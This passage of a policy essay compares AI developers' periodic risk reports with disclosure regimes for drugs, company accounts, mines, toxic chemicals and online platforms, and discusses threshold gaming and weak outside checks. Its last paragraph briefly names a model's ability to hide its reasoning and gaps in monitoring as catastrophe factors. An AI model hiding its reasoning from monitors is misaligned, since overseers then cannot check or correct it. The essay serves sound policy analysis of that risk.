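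About a fifth of the European Medicines Agency's reviews of periodic drug safety reports lead to a change in a drug's product information, such as a new warning, according to the agency's annual counts. That is a high rate for a routine document. However, regulators also learn about side effects from individual cases and new studies, so the counts don't establish how many of the warnings depended on the periodic reports.

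Most of the reports are confidential, but the regulator publishes the outcome of its review. California does not have to publish anything comparable about the summaries it receives from AI developers.

### How often companies publish their accounts

Federal rules in the United States required companies to report their finances annually from 1934, half-yearly from 1955 and quarterly from 1970. The New York Stock Exchange had asked its companies to report quarterly in 1929, but other exchanges did not do so until the 1960s. Because companies changed at different times, researchers can compare those that had just started reporting more often with those whose schedule stayed the same.

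*Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) studies the effect of more frequent financial reporting on investment from 1950 to 1970. Companies that had to report more often cut their yearly investment in fixed assets by about 1.5 to 1.9 percent of total assets, relative to a comparison group. They had been investing about 9 percent of their assets a year, so this was a cut of roughly a fifth, and it lasted at least five years.

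The companies' productivity and sales growth fell after the cut, whereas productivity should have risen if more frequent reports had stopped managers from wasting money. The cuts were also concentrated in industries where investments take longer to pay off, and short-term assets such as inventories did not fall similarly. Kraft and colleagues conclude that much of the cut in investment came from short-termism.

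The theory behind this assumes only that managers care about the near-term share price and that investors cannot tell a promising long-term project from a bad one. Early results from both look poor, so a manager who has to publish results every quarter may avoid the promising project too. Investors expect this and value the company lower, but a manager who invested for the long term would still see the share price fall because of the weak early results.

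AI developers could face a similar temptation. A safety team that has to show progress in every report may build a new filter instead of starting research that will take three years. Anthropic's three-month testing cycle, which took time away from developing better tests, may have been a small example.

British evidence on investment points the other way. The UK required companies to publish quarterly statements from 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2019) found in *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* that neither change had much effect on investment. The financial crisis began soon after the rule took effect, but the result held when they excluded 2008 to 2010.

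The British statements were much less demanding than American ones, which may explain the difference. Companies had to describe their financial position and any important events, but did not have to give sales or earnings figures. Nallareddy and colleagues found that many companies stopped giving figures they had previously volunteered.

| Share of companies | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave quarterly sales and earnings figures: all companies | 16% | 8% |
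| Gave quarterly sales and earnings figures: those that already reported quarterly by choice | 52% | 19% |
| Gave forecasts of annual sales or earnings | 28% | 50% |

One likely reason is that companies concluded from the rule that a general description was enough. Similarly, if lawmakers require only a short summary, an AI developer that now publishes a detailed report may decide to provide only that. The increase in forecasts is more encouraging, because companies provided some useful information that the rule did not require.

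### What investors learn from more reports

Several studies suggest that more frequent financial reporting helps investors. The SEC, which regulates US public companies, reviewed the research when it proposed half-yearly reporting in May 2026. It cites work by Fu and colleagues covering 1951 to 1973, which found that more frequent reporting narrowed the information gap between investors and lowered companies' cost of raising equity. A comparison of 49 countries found that analysts' forecasts were more accurate where companies had to report quarterly.

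A study by Butler and colleagues is less favourable to mandates. Share prices reflected earnings news sooner at companies that chose to report more often, but there was no significant improvement at companies forced to. Companies that volunteer may differ from the rest in other ways, so a mandatory AI risk report may not be as informative as Anthropic's voluntary ones.

Investors often know the main news before a quarterly report comes out. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026), written by a group of academics, describes a study of more than 240,000 filings from 1996 to 2006. About 80 percent of the quarterly reports came after an earnings announcement, and share prices barely reacted to them.

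The academics do not conclude that quarterly reports are useless. Each report is standardised, an accountant has reviewed it, and other people can search it and hold the company to it. Earnings announcements are more selective, and managers who intervene more in reporting earnings tend to include fewer supplementary figures in them. AI risk reports may similarly be more useful as a complete record than as news, since system cards and incident reports often come first.

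The academics also cite evidence that companies were more likely to revise earnings announcements they had issued before their auditors finished. The academics propose letting companies publish without waiting, provided they disclose whether anyone independent has reviewed the figures. The same rule would suit risk reports, because AI developers also have to choose between publishing quickly and waiting for an outside review.

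### The American argument over half-yearly reports

The SEC's proposal would let companies file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones, in addition to the annual report. They would still have to announce certain important events soon after they happened. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) reported in late November that the change was still a proposal and that the final rules on the agency's agenda were expected in early 2027.

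The SEC estimates that a company that switched would save $198,000 a year in direct costs. Its paperwork estimates assume that 1,195 companies, a fifth of the total, would file the new report, which would put the combined saving at about $237 million a year. The work involved varies widely between companies. In a 2019 survey by the stock exchange Nasdaq, companies spent an average of 853 hours on each quarterly report, while the median was 300.

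Supporters of the SEC's proposal to make quarterly reports optional argue that quarterly reporting encourages short-term thinking and discourages companies from listing their shares. *SEC proposes allowing public companies to opt out of quarterly earnings reports* (McGee, Gillison and Sen) names JPMorgan Chase among the supporters. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that three groups representing financial professionals, including the CFA Institute, warned of wider information gaps and higher costs for advisers and their clients. Ordinary investors could lose most, since large funds can buy other sources of data.

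Public opposition seems strong, but its size is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *Proposed Rules Could Decrease Reporting Requirements For Public Companies* (2026) reported more than 5,000 comments, whereas The Daily Upside's *SEC Is Revamping Earnings Season. Will Companies Really Ditch Quarterly Reports?* had put the number at roughly 37,000 by early July. *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), from the campaign group Keep It Quarterly, claims more than 200,000, with 99 percent opposed. Some of the gap may come from how each source counts form letters.

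Dropping a reporting rule may have less practical effect than either side expects. After the UK dropped its rule, only 9 percent of the companies in the study by Nallareddy and colleagues had stopped the extra reports by October 2016, and those that stopped were more likely to lose analyst coverage. According to research the SEC cites, companies in Austria mostly kept their quarterly reports after a similar change, but many cut the explanatory notes. Checks on whether AI developers keep up their reports should therefore cover the content as well as the dates.

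How often companies report may also matter less than managers' incentives. In an investor survey described in another letter on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 85 percent of respondents considered managers' pay and incentives significantly more important for long-term decisions than a 90-day change in reporting. Similarly, an AI developer that paid its executives for fast releases could undo much of the benefit of a careful report.

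The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025) proposes that public companies disclose serious AI incidents when they happen and describe their management of AI risks once a year. The proposal is modeled on a 2023 SEC rule on cyberattacks, which gives a company four business days to disclose an attack after deciding that investors would consider it important. The council believes the rule has made disclosures faster and easier to compare.

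However, the council's proposal is about risks to investors. A model could do great harm to outsiders without costing its developer much, and a near miss might have no financial effect at all. An AI safety rule would need triggers based on danger to the public.

### Mines and toxic chemicals

The best evidence that a recurring report can reduce physical harm comes from American mines. In 2010, after an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia, Congress required mine owners registered with the SEC to include safety records in their financial reports. A federal agency already published these records online, so the law brought existing information to a new audience.

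Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared those owners' mines with mines the law did not cover. Safety citations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent relative to the other mines. Labour productivity also fell, which suggests that some of the improvement came from slower work.

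Mine operators report injuries themselves, so a fall in injuries alone could have meant they were hiding more. Citations come from federal inspectors, which makes the result more convincing. The remaining doubt is whether the explosion put more pressure on large listed companies than on other owners for reasons unrelated to the reports.

The study gives some support to collecting facts about AI safety in one prominent document, even if most are already in system cards. But mine owners had investors who could sell their shares, and share prices fell after disclosures of serious safety violations. An AI report needs readers with similar influence to have a similar effect.

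Since 1987, many American factories have had to report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

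Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999, but actual releases fell by less. A factory has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a threshold amount in a year. If its use drops from just above that threshold to just below, its reported releases drop to zero even though it still releases almost as much. Bennear's *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) estimated that this could explain up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

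Factories may also estimate their releases instead of measuring them. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the factories' reports with government air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always match the monitors' readings. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid also had unusual patterns of digits, which can indicate inaccurate reporting.

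AI reports have thresholds too. A developer that must report only models that pose "significantly greater" risks can report fewer by judging more of them to be just below the threshold. Outsiders can't check a company's claims about its internal models the way they can check pollution reports with air monitors, although embedded evaluators could eventually provide such a check.

### Online platforms

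The EU's Digital Services Act is the closest match in form to periodic risk reports for AI models. At least once a year, platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the serious risks their services pose, for example to children, elections and public health. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover.

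The first platforms had to complete their assessments by late August 2023, but the public did not see them until around November 2024. The law lets a platform wait to publish until three months after it receives its audit report, so some assessments came out about 15 months after the completion deadline. For Anthropic, the maximum gap between coverage date and publication is 30 days.

A coalition of civil society groups reviewed the first round in 2025. It found that platforms concentrated on harmful content from users and paid too little attention to their own design, such as the systems that recommend posts. It also found little data that outsiders could use to check whether the platforms' safeguards worked, and little evidence that platforms had consulted the people at risk. These groups campaign for stricter rules, so they are not neutral, but anyone can compare their criticisms with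 the published reports.

AI developers could easily make the same mistakes. A company may prefer to write about criminals who misuse its models rather than its own decision to give the models more autonomy. It could also describe dozens of safeguards without showing that any reduced harm.

The act has had at least one clear effect. In April 2024, TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first submitting the risk assessment the law requires for such features. The Commission, which had the power to stop the product, opened proceedings over the missing report and threatened to suspend the rewards. That threat led TikTok to withdraw them within days, and it later made a binding promise not to bring them back in the EU.

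### Four conditions for disclosure to work

Disclosure has the best record where readers can compare companies, someone can act on the information, outsiders can check it, and lying is costly.

| Regime | Comparable measure | Who can act | Who checks | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety records | Injuries and citations | Investors, federal inspectors | Inspectors, for citations | Fewer injuries and citations |
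| Toxics Release Inventory | Weight of each chemical | Investors, neighbours, regulators | Limited checks; many figures are estimates | Real reductions, probably overstated |
| US quarterly accounts | Standard accounting figures | Investors, lenders, regulator | Accountants review them | Better-informed investors, but perhaps less investment |
| EU drug safety reports | Side effects and patients exposed | Regulators | Regulators | Changes to about a fifth of drugs reviewed |
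| EU platform assessments | Few common measures | European Commission | Auditors paid by the platform | One feature withdrawn; weak first reports |

The greatest weakness of AI risk reports is that their measures are hard to compare, because their ratings have no fixed meaning and their tests keep changing. Even counting incidents the same way across companies would help. Agreeing on a definition of an incident would matter more than perfecting it, provided someone watched for companies exploiting its limits.

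Officials have some power over developers, but the readers of Anthropic's public report have only informal influence. Investors may help less than they did with mines, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who do not own the company.

Outside checks on frontier AI models are improving, but they still depend mostly on developers' consent. By contrast, American law requires federal inspectors to examine every underground mine at least four times a year, and the owner cannot choose the inspector or veto the findings.

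California's fine for misleading statements about catastrophic risk is small for the largest developers. US law is much stricter about financial accounts. A public company's chief executive and finance chief must personally certify its quarterly accounts and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. AI laws could require similar certification for the factual parts of a risk report, though certification would make less sense for an honest judgment about an uncertain risk.

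### Where the analogy fails

There are too few frontier developers for the methods used in these studies. Researchers could detect a 13 percent fall in injuries because they had records from thousands of mines. If all frontier developers together had ten serious incidents a year, a 13 percent fall would be about one incident, but the number would typically vary by about three from year to year through chance alone.

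Catastrophes are also too rare to show whether an AI developer is improving. Miners get hurt and factories release chemicals every year, so readers can see whether those companies are improving. If five AI developers went four years without a catastrophe, that record would still be consistent with a yearly risk as high as 14 percent at each company, because at that level they would have about a 5 percent chance of getting through the four years without one. Near misses are more common, but the number reported also depends on how hard a company looks for them.

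AI also changes faster than anything else in the table. A ton of lead is as toxic this year as last year, and an accountant can compare sales over a decade. A developer that reports the same number of incidents two years in a row may have become safer if its models did ten times as much work, or more dangerous if they gained access to more important systems.

The lack of an agreed unit of risk may be the hardest problem to fix. The weight of a chemical release is a poor measure of harm, since a small release of one substance can be worse than a large release of another, but regulators can at least correct for this with toxicity data. Nobody has comparable data for combining a model's ability to hide its reasoning, a gap in its monitoring and a weak classifier into a single probability of catastrophe.
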